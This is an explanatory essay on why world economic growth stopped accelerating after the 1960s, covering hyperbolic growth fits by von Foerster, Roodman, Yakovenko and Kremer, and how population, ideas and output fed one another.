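# Why world economic growth stopped accelerating after the 1960s, and whether AI could restart it

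## The long acceleration and the curve fitted to it

World economic growth is the yearly increase in everything that people produce. For most of the past twelve thousand years it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime, but on the whole it sped up as the world's population and output grew. This acceleration stopped some time after the 1960s. Economists disagree about why, and their explanations have different implications for whether artificial intelligence could restart the acceleration.

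World economic output is usually measured by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2020) estimated that GWP grew about 46,000-fold, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 prices. Most of that increase came from population, which grew about 1,900-fold, from 4 million to 7.6 billion, while income per person grew 24-fold.

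A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. Doubling times are often easier to picture, and dividing 70 by the growth rate gives a good approximation of the doubling time in years. At 1% a year, output doubles in about 70 years, and at 3.5% it doubles in about 20. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, so it grew by an average of a little under 4% a year.

World totals combine countries that grow in different ways. A poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already use, and it slows down once it has caught up, as Japan did. The frontier, meaning the country or countries with the highest technology and income per person, has nobody to copy. Economists usually use the United States to represent it, and income per person there has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. For earlier centuries, Roodman used France, which was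 near the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has good wage and price records from the late thirteenth century on.

### Constant doublings and shrinking doublings

Money in a savings account at a fixed interest rate grows exponentially. The rate doesn't depend on the balance, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling is faster than the last.

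The table compares estimated doubling times for GWP, starting from about $205 billion in 1420, with those under exponential and hyperbolic growth. The first doubling in the estimates took 286 years, so both patterns start there. In the exponential column, every doubling takes 286 years, and in the hyperbolic column, each takes half as long as the one before.

| GWP reaches | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth | Estimated GWP |
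|---|---|---|---|
| $410 billion | 286 years | 286 years | 286 years (about 1706) |
| $820 billion | 286 | 143 | 126 (1832) |
| $1.6 trillion | 286 | 72 | 56 (1888) |
| $3.3 trillion | 286 | 36 | 33 (1921) |
| $6.6 trillion | 286 | 18 | 34 (1954) |
| $13.1 trillion | 286 | 9 | 15 (1969) |

The last column comes from interpolating between the dated estimates in Roodman's series, so the individual figures are rough. Still, no exponential curve comes anywhere near them. The halving pattern does decently, if a bit too fast towards the end. (The doubling after 1969 took longer again, about 19 years.)

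Growth accelerated less steadily before these five and a half centuries. The acceleration is clear over millennia but easy to miss over a few centuries. The first doubling after 10,000 BCE took roughly 6,000 years, the next three took about a thousand years each, and the one after that took under 500. The following doubling took more than 1,200 years and ended early in the ninth century CE.

### The growth equation

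One equation covers both patterns. Let Y be the size of the economy, or of the population, and g its growth rate:

g = sY^B

The constant s sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If B is 0, Y^B equals 1 and the growth rate stays at s, which is exponential growth. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast if B is 1, and about 41% faster if B is 0.5.

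The case B = 1 is easy to solve. Write N for the size, since people first used this case for population. The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the size, so the yearly increase is

dN/dt = sN²

Now follow 1/N instead of N. Its rate of change is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, the N² cancels, and what remains is −s. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, along a straight line, and a straight line that slopes downward has to reach zero. Call the date when it does so T, and write C for 1/s:

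1/N = (T − t)/C, which is the same as N = C/(T − t)

As 1/N goes to zero at date T, the population N goes to infinity, which makes T a finite-time singularity. The equation must stop describing real populations before then. Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before T. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), so the population grows at 2% a year when 50 years remain and at 4% when 25 remain.

Nothing hangs on B being exactly 1. For any B above 0 the same trick works on Y^(−B) in place of 1/N. That quantity falls by sB every year, so from a starting size Y₀ it reaches zero after

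1/(B × sY₀^B) years

Since sY₀^B is the starting growth rate, Y reaches infinity after 1/(B × starting growth rate) years. The doubling times give the same result without calculus. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last, and because that fraction is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. A smaller positive B makes the total longer relative to the first doubling, but still finite. With B = 1 the total is twice the first doubling, so the hyperbolic column in the table would never pass 572 years, however far it was extended. With B = 0.55 the total is a little over three times the first doubling, and with B = 0.1 it is about fifteen times.

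### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, were the first to fit this equation to human history. *Doomsday* (1960) starts from the standard model of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth. When there are more fruit flies in a bottle, each gets less food, and their numbers level off. The three suspected that humans were different because humans communicate. Communication lets people form coalitions against nature, and larger coalitions may be more effective, in which case more people would mean faster growth.

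To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and then threw out any that looked like copies of one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly the simple hyperbola N = C/(T − t), with B of about 1.01. The typical miss was 7%, which is good going for a three-constant formula over two thousand years of guesswork about population.

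The date 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date has a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming the day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Roodman suspects that the three colleagues chose the date first, somewhat informally, and then fitted the other constants with that date fixed.

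Von Foerster and colleagues also used the formula playfully. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the formula and the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a single first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They wrote that our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They also seriously proposed that societies bring the birth rate down to about half its level, or just over two children per family, through a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, takes that discussion as evidence that von Foerster never expected the curve to run its course.

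The prediction failed, and world population was a little over 8 billion when the day arrived. The formula had stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed.

The hyperbola has held up better than the prediction made from it. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses current data to plot the inverse of population, 1/N, against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero, meaning infinite population, in 2030, only a few years from the date in the 1960 formula. But this hyperbola fits the data only from about 1700. Before then, population followed a much slower curve that would not have reached infinity until 3130.

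### From population to output

Population does not measure the growth that comes from people getting richer. Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, preferred to use output, reasoning that the value of what people produce is a better sign of their capacity to innovate than their number. He also preferred to start in 10,000 BCE. Estimates exist for a million years ago, but they are conjecture, and they cover a time before language, when ideas could perhaps spread no faster than the descendants of whoever had them.

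No one recorded the world's output in 10,000 BCE, so the figure comes from multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 a year each, the amount that the economic historian Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence. The population estimates rest on evidence such as ancient Chinese and Roman censuses and on how many people a given kind of farming can feed. Most of the early estimates come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his paper, Roodman (2020) quotes their assurance that they did "not often" pull numbers out of the sky.

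For income per person, Roodman used Maddison's estimates for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards. Between those early dates, he assumed that income moved with population. The resulting estimates barely change over millennia, from $400 in 10,000 BCE to $467 in the year 1 and $453 in the year 1000. Ancient GWP in this series is therefore nearly proportional to population, and any acceleration before about 1500 comes mostly from the population estimates.

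Roodman could have made other choices. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He used that relationship to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth. He then multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, to allow for goods that money could not buy in 1800 at any price. With both steps, world output in 10,000 BCE comes to $0.37 billion, less than a quarter of Roodman's figure.

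The disagreement makes only a modest difference to the result. When Roodman reran his analysis on De Long's numbers, with both series cut off in 2000, the growth exponent fell from 0.60 to 0.52. He also gave ancient data points about a third of the weight of modern ones, based on error ranges that run from 1% for the year 2000 to 100% for 10,000 BCE. With all the figures shifted up or down by amounts in line with those ranges, the exponent stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. That is reassuring about errors that all lean the same way, but less so about an error in the shape of the series, which is a separate dispute.

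### Adding chance to the curve

Earlier curve-fitters had mostly drawn a smooth line and treated the data's distance from it as error, as if the economy returned to a fixed path after each shock. Roodman instead built randomness into his model at every instant. He thought that a plague or a lost war lowers the level from which all later growth starts, and that if growth depends on size, the delay compounds. Such a model also copes better with uneven gaps in the data, and his first two data points are 5,000 years apart while his last two are only nine. Finally, he hoped that including chance would soften the conclusion by making infinite output possible but not certain.

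His model extends the growth equation with two terms:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The part with s and B is the growth equation from above, written as an increase instead of a percentage. The term δY makes output decay at a steady rate, as buildings fall down and people lose skills. In the last term, dW is one tiny step of a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the form of this term largely for convenience. With it, Y^(−B), the quantity that falls to zero in the plain equation, follows an equation that financial economists already knew how to solve. He acknowledges that the model may misjudge how random history has been as a result.

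The model, fitted to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with one observation per decade after 1950, gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is far from 0, the value for exponential growth, and a formal test decisively rejects an exponential version of the model. Roodman used the fitted model to simulate 10,000 histories from the Stone Age starting point. The simulated histories vary enormously. In one small batch, one took off before 3000 BCE, while others still had not done so by 5000 CE. Actual GWP runs mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

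He then started the simulations from 2019. Even with randomness included, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability of never reaching it is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

The date is easy to check by hand. With GWP in billions of dollars the fitted s is 0.000147, so the growth rate at the 2019 level should be about 7% a year, and 1/(0.55 × 0.07) is about 26 years. That lands in the mid-2040s. (Actual growth in 2019 was about 3%.)

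The 16 years measure how precisely the data determine the median date if the model is right, but don't account for the possibility that it is wrong. Modest changes to the sample also move the date. Using every annual figure after 1950 gives 2073, and adding the observations from before 10,000 BCE gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the modern data are ten-yearly or annual. Fitting the model to population alone gives about the same exponent as fitting it to GWP but a median date of 2175, presumably because fertility has fallen worldwide.

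### A good fit and an impossible forecast

Without the random term, GWP on the curve that ends in 2047 passes $500 trillion in 2037, about seven times the 2019 level. It reaches $30.7 quadrillion by the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. No economy can do that on a planet with a finite supply of energy. The economist Robert Solow, whose 1950s growth model is still the textbook one, made fun of such results, in which a quantity passes any bound "before Christmas" rather than just eventually.

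The equation is hard to discard because it fits twelve thousand years of admittedly rough data with very few constants, while the exponential curve that most people would use instead fits badly. Roodman also showed that standard growth models produce a very similar equation once technology and population are allowed to depend on output, instead of growing at rates that the modeller assumes.

Roodman treats a singularity as physicists do, as a sign that someone has pushed an equation past the conditions in which it holds, and that some factor once too small to matter has begun to matter. He suggests a few candidates for that factor. New inventions take time to spread, whereas in the calculus they spread instantly. People change their behaviour when circumstances change, and production uses up natural resources. When he added resource depletion to one simulated economy, it took off much as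 before, and then output crashed to zero.

So any growth equation with B above zero must break down before T. The equation does not specify when this will happen, or whether growth will then level off, collapse or continue at a very high but finite rate.

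## When growth stopped accelerating, and by how much

The claim that growth stopped accelerating can mean three things: the growth rate stopped rising, the growth rate fell, or the level of population or output dropped below the fitted curve. These can happen decades apart. A hyperbola requires a growth rate that keeps rising, so even steady growth of 3% a year departs from it. The level takes much longer to fall below the curve because it builds up over many years of growth. If earlier growth put the level above the curve, it can stay there for a while after growth slows.

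Population growth peaked a few years after 1960, the date people often give for the break, and population fell below the curve only after 1990. Growth in income per person at the frontier stopped accelerating around 1900.

### World population

*Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) uses United Nations estimates to put the peak in 1963, at over 2% a year. Roodman puts it at 2.1%, in 1968. Population growth was close to 2% for most of that decade, so the exact year matters little.

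Population growth slowed only slightly at first, and most of the fall came after the 1980s. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives rates of 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which also draws on UN data, gives roughly 1.2% for the start of the 2000s and 0.8% for the year to October 2025. The number of people added each year kept rising for longer, from about 67 million in the 1960s to 88 million in the 1980s, and has since fallen to 69 million.

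When the level fell below the curve depends on which curve is used. Population stayed above the 1960 doomsday formula for decades. For 1980, the formula gives 3.97 billion people, but the actual population was 4.45 billion. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The formula and the actual population met in about 1994, and by 2000 the formula was more than 10% too high.

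Yet Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, put the break about six decades ago. They were looking at growth rates instead of levels. On a hyperbola the inverse of the growth rate is the number of years left before T, so it falls along a straight line. They found that their 206 population figures follow such a line for about 290 years and then turn away from it. (They smoothed those figures out of scattered estimates first, so the 290 years are less exact than they sound.)

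### A worked example

The hyperbola that Yakovenko fitted to the population data since 1700 has C = 2.63 × 10¹¹ and T = 2030. For 1965, which is 65 years before T, the curve gives a population of 2.63 × 10¹¹ / 65, or 4.05 billion, and a growth rate of 1/65, or 1.5% a year. The table repeats the calculation for three later years.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
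|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4.05 billion | 3.34 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 5.26 billion | 4.45 billion | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 8.77 billion | 6.16 billion | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 37.6 billion | 8.06 billion | 14.3% | 0.9% |

In 1965 population was growing faster than the curve required. The two rates crossed in about 1976. By then actual growth had slowed slightly and the required rate was climbing, which it did ever more steeply afterwards.

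The curve is already 21% above the actual population level in 1965. Measured against Kremer's estimates, it is between 18% and 32% too high at every date from 1850 to 1990. The gap grew beyond that range only in the mid-1990s, so the growth rate diverged from the curve about two decades before the population level did.

The curve runs high because Yakovenko wanted a single formula that would also cover the slowdown. He replaced the hyperbola with

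N = C / √((T − t)² + τ²)

where τ is 32 years. Long before T the extra term hardly matters and the formula behaves like a hyperbola. At T itself the population reaches C/τ, or about 8.2 billion, instead of infinity, and then declines. Physicists call this an avoided crossing, since the inverse of population heads towards zero and turns back before touching it. The extra term always pulls the new curve below the plain hyperbola, so the hyperbola has to pass above the data if the new curve is to pass through them.

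The new formula matches population levels well, giving 4.43 billion for 1980, 6.0 billion for 2000 and 8.03 billion for 2023, all within 3% of the actual figures. It matches growth rates poorly. Its growth rate peaks in 1998 at 1/64, or 1.6% a year, while the actual rate peaked three decades earlier and at a higher level.

Its forecast also already looks too low. Yakovenko expected population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but it reached that number in 2025, according to the UN-based figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). He used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but the difference amounts to only months. The UN projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development research institute.

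Statistics Times gives a world population of 8.301 billion for 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year. At that rate, the population would be about 8.33 billion on 13 November 2026, the doomsday date of the 1960 formula. Yakovenko's plain hyperbola gives 84 billion for the same day. It also implies that a population of 8.33 billion, whatever the date, should grow by 264 million people a year, nearly four times the actual increase.

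### Output and income by period

Growth in output and growth in population stopped accelerating at different times. The table gives average growth in per cent a year. Figures up to 2000 follow Maddison's estimates. After that, world output comes from Roodman's series, population from the UN and American income from the US national accounts.

| | 1870–1913 | 1913–50 | 1950–73 | 1973–2000 | 2000–2019 |
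|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output (GWP) | 2.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| World population | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| World income per person | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| US income per person | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The growth rate of world output stopped rising after the 1950–73 boom and fell by more than a third. It then partly recovered, and even its low point was well above any rate before 1913. Growth in world income per person followed the same path with wider swings. It halved after 1973 but has recovered most of that loss since 2000.

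The newest figures are weaker. UN DESA's *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) forecasts world growth of 2.5% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027, down from 3.0% in 2025, as reported by the news site Zawya. The UN's economists blame the conflict in the Middle East and higher energy prices, and say AI-driven trade and investment are among the few things helping. Their figures aren't quite comparable with the table's because they weight countries by market exchange rates, which give less weight to poorer, faster-growing economies than Maddison's prices do. Still, with population growing by 0.8%, the 2.5% forecast means income per person would grow by about 1.7%.

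The United States doesn't fit the same dates. Growth in American income per person has fluctuated around an average of about 1.8% a year since 1870. It was fastest in 1950–73 and slowest in the years since 2000. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) looked at income and output in the United States, England and France over different periods. Growth accelerates clearly in data starting in 1700 or 1800, but very little in data starting in about 1900. So growth in the frontier economies stopped rising around 1900, while world population growth kept accelerating for another six decades.

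Productivity growth at the frontier slowed later, in 1973. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, American output per hour of work rose by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, and by about half that from 1973 to 1995. It then grew at close to 3% a year for a decade before dropping back to about 1.5%. The 1973 slowdown can't explain why frontier income stopped accelerating, because that happened seventy years earlier.

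### Frontier growth, catch-up and population

Davidson notes that many economists split the growth of world output into three parts: growth of income per person at the frontier, catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth. The table above is enough for a rough version of this split, with the US as the frontier. Subtracting population growth and growth in US income per person from the growth of world output leaves a remainder, which is how much faster or slower average income grew in the world than in the US.

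| Percentage points a year | 1950–73 | 1973–2000 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Frontier growth | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Net catch-up | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| World output | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

World growth fell by 1.8 percentage points after 1973, the most visible slowdown in the world figures. Most of the fall, 1.0 point, came from poorer countries, on net, no longer gaining on the United States. Slower growth at the frontier accounts for 0.5 points, and slower population growth for only 0.3 at that stage.

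Most of the earlier catch-up happened in Western Europe and Japan. Between 1950 and 1973, income per person grew by about 4% a year in Western Europe and 8% in Japan, against 2.5% in the United States. Some of this was recovery from the war. Japan's income per person in 1950 was still about a third below its 1940 level, which it regained only in the mid-1950s. After that, the growth was true catch-up. In 1950, income per person was a little under half the American level in Western Europe and a fifth of it in Japan, and by 1973 both had reached about two thirds. Growth in both then slowed to about 2% a year, roughly the American rate.

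If incomes in Western Europe and Japan had grown only as fast as American incomes from 1950 to 1973, world output would have grown by about 4.3% a year instead of 4.9%. The difference of 0.6 points is slightly larger than net catch-up in the table, because the other regions' combined contribution was negative. The calculation is crude, because richer Europeans and Japanese also bought American goods and invented things that Americans used, so American growth would have been slower too. But it means that recovery and catch-up in the two regions can't explain most of the boom. Even without them, 1950–73 would have been the fastest period of growth on record, because the United States grew rapidly and world population grew by nearly 2% a year.

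The minus sign for 1973–2000 reflects a world average, and regions differed widely. China was growing quickly by then, while incomes in much of Africa, Latin America and the former Soviet Union fell further behind. Population also grew fastest in poor countries, which lowers the world average even if no country does worse.

By Maddison's estimates, China's share of world output rose from about 5% in 1973 to 12% in 2000 and 17% in 2008. China added roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to world growth between 1973 and 2000, and about 0.9 points between 2000 and 2008, when it supplied nearly a third of the increase in world output.

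The recovery in world growth since 2000 therefore depends on catch-up. Population growth and frontier growth together contributed 4.4 percentage points in 1950–73 but only 2.4 in 2000–2019. Catch-up slows as countries approach the frontier, so it can support world growth for some decades but not indefinitely.

### How unusual the slowdown was

World output stayed near its fitted curve for much longer than population did. Roodman's curve without randomness, which reaches infinity in 2047, implies output of about $14 trillion in 1973, $32 trillion in 2000 and $80 trillion in 2019. The actual figures were $16 trillion, $37 trillion and $74 trillion, so output was above the curve until some time in the 2010s. Output grew about as fast as the curve from 1973 to 2000. It grew clearly more slowly only after 2000, at 3.7% a year compared with about 5% for the curve.

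That comparison is lenient because Roodman fitted the curve to data that already included the slowdown. He also ran a stricter test. For 1820, for example, he fitted his model, which includes random shocks, only to data up to 1700. He then simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820 and checked where actual output fell among them. He did this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly from the lowest percentiles to the highest, without high or low results clustering together.

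The results do cluster. Output in 1820, at $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the model's data by then included the early industrial revolution. Davidson reports that output was unremarkable in 1980, between the 40th and 50th percentiles, but low in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019, each time between the 20th and 30th.

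None of those four results is strange on its own, but if the model were right, four particular results in a row would all fall below the 30th percentile less than 1% of the time. Three in a row would all fall above the 90th percentile one time in a thousand, so by this test the nineteenth century departed from the earlier pattern more sharply than the late twentieth did, though toward faster growth. Both runs look more remarkable than they are because they were picked out after the results were known. Davidson adds that Roodman's model treats each period's luck as independent of the last. If good and bad decades tend to come in runs, the recent figures are less surprising.

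The test can also miss a gradual slowdown, because each round starts from the latest actual figure, so a shortfall in one decade doesn't count against the next. To measure the accumulated slowdown, Davidson compared it with earlier ones. From 200 BCE to 1000 CE, growth was slower than in the previous thousand years, and output rose only 1.7-fold. Between 1200 and 1400 it didn't rise at all. Both times the acceleration resumed. The present slowdown has been short by comparison, at about fifty years from 1970 to 2020, but output grew 5.4-fold in that time. If growth depends on the size of the economy, as in the hyperbolic equation, the increase in output matters more than the number of years, because a 5.4-fold increase should have raised the growth rate a lot. Davidson takes this as weak evidence of a systematic cause and not just a run of bad luck.

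The evidence from frontier economies is stronger. Growth there has not accelerated for about 120 years, during which output has grown ten- to fifteen-fold, so Davidson judges the departure from accelerating growth to be two to three times as large as in world output. When Roodman fitted his model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the median forecast, and most were between the 20th and 35th percentiles, even though France was catching up with the United States for part of that time.

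A defender of the smooth curve could reply that the model describes the world economy, not any one country. Perhaps the frontier advances in spurts, when one discovery opens the way to many others, and poorer countries catch up in between. Something like this happened after 2000, when American growth was weak and China's was strong. Davidson answers that catch-up would have to speed up by just the right amount whenever the frontier slowed, which would be a surprising coincidence. World output also can't keep accelerating for long unless the frontier does too, because the countries catching up would run out of things to copy.

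## How output, population and ideas fed one another

The best-known explanation for the long acceleration is a loop between people, ideas and output. More people come up with more ideas, and better ideas let the same land produce more. Until about two centuries ago, most of the extra output went to feeding more people, who came up with more ideas.

### From people to ideas

The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. If one person in a million has a useful idea each year, a population of 4 million produces four ideas and a population of 400 million produces 400.

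Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Every farmer who knows the design of a plough can build one, even though only one farmer at a time can use each plough. Roodman quotes Thomas Jefferson's comparison with a candle: "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me". So all 400 million people can benefit from all 400 ideas. If they had to divide up ideas like food, the larger population would be no better off, because each person's share would be the same.

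Ideas cross borders, though sometimes slowly, so the technology available in a country depends on how many people's ideas can reach it, wherever they live. More populous countries are therefore not necessarily richer. Kremer compares Belgium with Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belgium has fewer people, but it can draw on technologies from at least as many inventors, and it has the skills and institutions to use them.

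A more serious objection is that crowding makes people poorer, and poor people may invent less. Kremer calculated that if land accounts for a third of production, which he considered a generous estimate, extra people would reduce the total flow of ideas only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. And over the long run population grew because technology had improved, so its growth didn't have to lower incomes.

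### From output to people

The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus, who published his essay on population in 1798. When income rose above a certain level, births outnumbered deaths. The growing population then had less land per person, and income fell back. Better technology therefore led to more people, with little lasting change in living standards. The demographer Ronald Lee estimated that real wages in England were about the same in 1800 as in 1300. Income could settle above bare subsistence, and the level could differ between countries with different customs about having children.

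In growth theory, this makes population an accumulable input, meaning that its quantity rises when output rises. Machines, unlike land, are also accumulable, because people invest part of what they produce in new ones. Technology is accumulable too if more output means more people and more people means more ideas.

Most twentieth-century growth models treated population as independent of output. Le Fur (2025), in *Inside the black box of population growth*, traces this to the economist Roy Harrod, who argued in 1948 that population could be taken as given when studying industrial countries. Solow also took it as given in his main model. This simplification was reasonable for rich countries after the war, but it removes the mechanism that may have driven growth for the previous ten thousand years.

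### Kremer's simple model

In 1988, Lee combined the two effects in a model with fixed natural resources, where higher income makes the population grow faster and a larger population makes technology improve faster. He followed the economist Ester Boserup, who thought that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objected that rising incomes should then have weakened the pressure to invent, but the pace of invention rose along with incomes. He kept the structure of Lee's model but explained faster technological progress by the number of inventors instead of need.

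The two models also differ mathematically. In Lee's, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so doubling both adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Growth can keep accelerating, but Roodman points out that it never reaches infinity in finite time. Acceleration alone therefore doesn't imply a singularity.

Kremer's simple version takes only a few lines to derive. Output Y depends on technology A, population N and land. The amount of land never changes, so it can be set to 1:

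Y = A × N^(1−θ)

Here θ is the share of land in production. Because 1 − θ is less than 1, twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. Dividing by N gives income per person:

y = A × N^(−θ)

Now add Malthus. Suppose that population adjusts at once to keep income at a fixed level ȳ. Solving for N gives

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/θ)

Technology alone now determines how many people there are. If θ is a third, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so a 26% improvement in technology supports twice as many people. In terms of growth rates,

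growth rate of N = (1/θ) × growth rate of A

The last assumption is that each person adds the same amount, δ, to the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δN

Substituting this into the line before it gives

growth rate of N = (δ/θ) × N

This is the growth equation with B = 1, the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted without an economic model. If technology had improved at a steady rate regardless of population, population would have grown exponentially.

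In *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, Collins (2013) notes that in the model, after a shock that shrinks the population, growth returns to the rate it had when the population was last that small. A population that suffers enough shocks may never become large. He and two colleagues added evolution to the model, reasoning that larger populations also have more mutations, some of which might make people more inventive. A shock then sets growth back less, because the survivors keep those traits.

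### When ideas get harder to find

The simple model assumes that a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. The ideas production function relaxes that assumption:

dA/dt = δN^λ A^φ

The whole population stands in for research effort here. The exponent λ is 1 if each person's contribution is independent of everyone else's, and lower if people duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the discovery of new technology. When φ is below 1 and the population is constant, technology grows at a falling rate.

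Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δN^λ A^(φ−1). With income held fixed, A is proportional to N^θ, so N^θ can replace A. The growth rate of population is then proportional to

N^(λ − θ(1 − φ))

The growth exponent B is therefore λ − θ(1 − φ), and growth accelerates when B is positive. The table shows some cases with λ = 1.

| φ | Land share θ | Growth exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 |
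| 0 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| −2.1 | 1/3 | −0.03 |
| −2.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

A small land share helps because technology then needs to improve only a little to support many more people. World population grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. At constant income and a land share of a third, that required only a fivefold improvement in technology, which left less room for ideas to become harder to find. The land share of 0.1 comes from a version of Kremer's model in which people also accumulate tools and other capital.

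The last two rows use a modern American estimate of φ that Roodman cites. The acceleration disappears when this estimate is combined with the larger land share. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) similarly found that Kremer's model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth when one of its main parameters is estimated from more recent data. But it is far from obvious that an estimate from modern research also applies to the invention of ploughs and irrigation.

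The formula also allows technology to accelerate without any effect from population. With λ = 0, a land share of a third and φ = 4, B is again 1. Kremer rejected this explanation because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which would have made its growth rate eight times higher if φ was 4. He conceded that φ might have been about 4 until recently and then fallen, but thought this unlikely at a time when science was becoming more systematic.

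### Why the growth rate rises

Roodman illustrates the acceleration with a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the amount of output at the start of that generation.

In the first generation, each input rises from 1 to 2. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, because it is like building a second copy of the economy that can use the same technology. Technology also doubles, which doubles output again, to 4. In the next generation, each input grows by 4, from 2 to 6, and output is 6 × 6 = 36. The table continues the example for one more generation and adds a comparison in which technology never improves.

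| Generation | Each input | Output | Increase in output | Output with technology fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 4-fold | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 9-fold | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold | 8 |

With technology fixed, output grows exponentially, doubling every generation. When technology grows too, the inputs that can be accumulated have increasing returns, so doubling all of them more than doubles output. The larger output allows a proportionally larger increase in the inputs, and the growth rate rises.

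Fixed land weakens this effect but doesn't necessarily remove it. In Kremer's model, doubling both technology and population multiplies output by 2^(2−θ), or about 3.2 if the land share, θ, is a third. Davidson adds that growth won't accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises steeply enough, as in the fourth row of the earlier table.

Inputs also wear out, and skills and knowledge can be lost. Roodman simulated an economy with these losses, starting population at 1 and the other inputs at 0.03117. The economy barely changed for a long time and then took off. When he started the other inputs at 0.03107, losses outpaced investment and the economy never took off.

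### Population growth against population

Kremer tested his model on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. For each of 37 periods, he compared the population at the start with its average growth rate over the period. The best-fitting line was

growth rate in % a year = −0.002 + 0.524 × population in billions

The standard error of the coefficient is 0.026, so the coefficient is clearly above zero. The constant is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as the simple model predicts. If technology had grown independently of population, the coefficient would have been about zero and the constant positive. The fitted line implies population growth of about 0.5% a year with 1 billion people and 1.6% with 3 billion. If population had followed this line from its 1960 level, it would have reached infinity in about 2023, close to the doomsday date.

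The most recent periods strongly influence this result, since both population and its growth rate were far higher then. But Kremer found nearly the same coefficient, 0.504, when he gave longer periods more weight. In his data, growth had also sped up long before the industrial revolution, averaging 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.073% from then to 1600. The early figures are largely guesswork. Random errors in them would make the relationship harder to find, because an undercount makes population look small and the growth that follows look fast. Systematic errors could bias the result either way.

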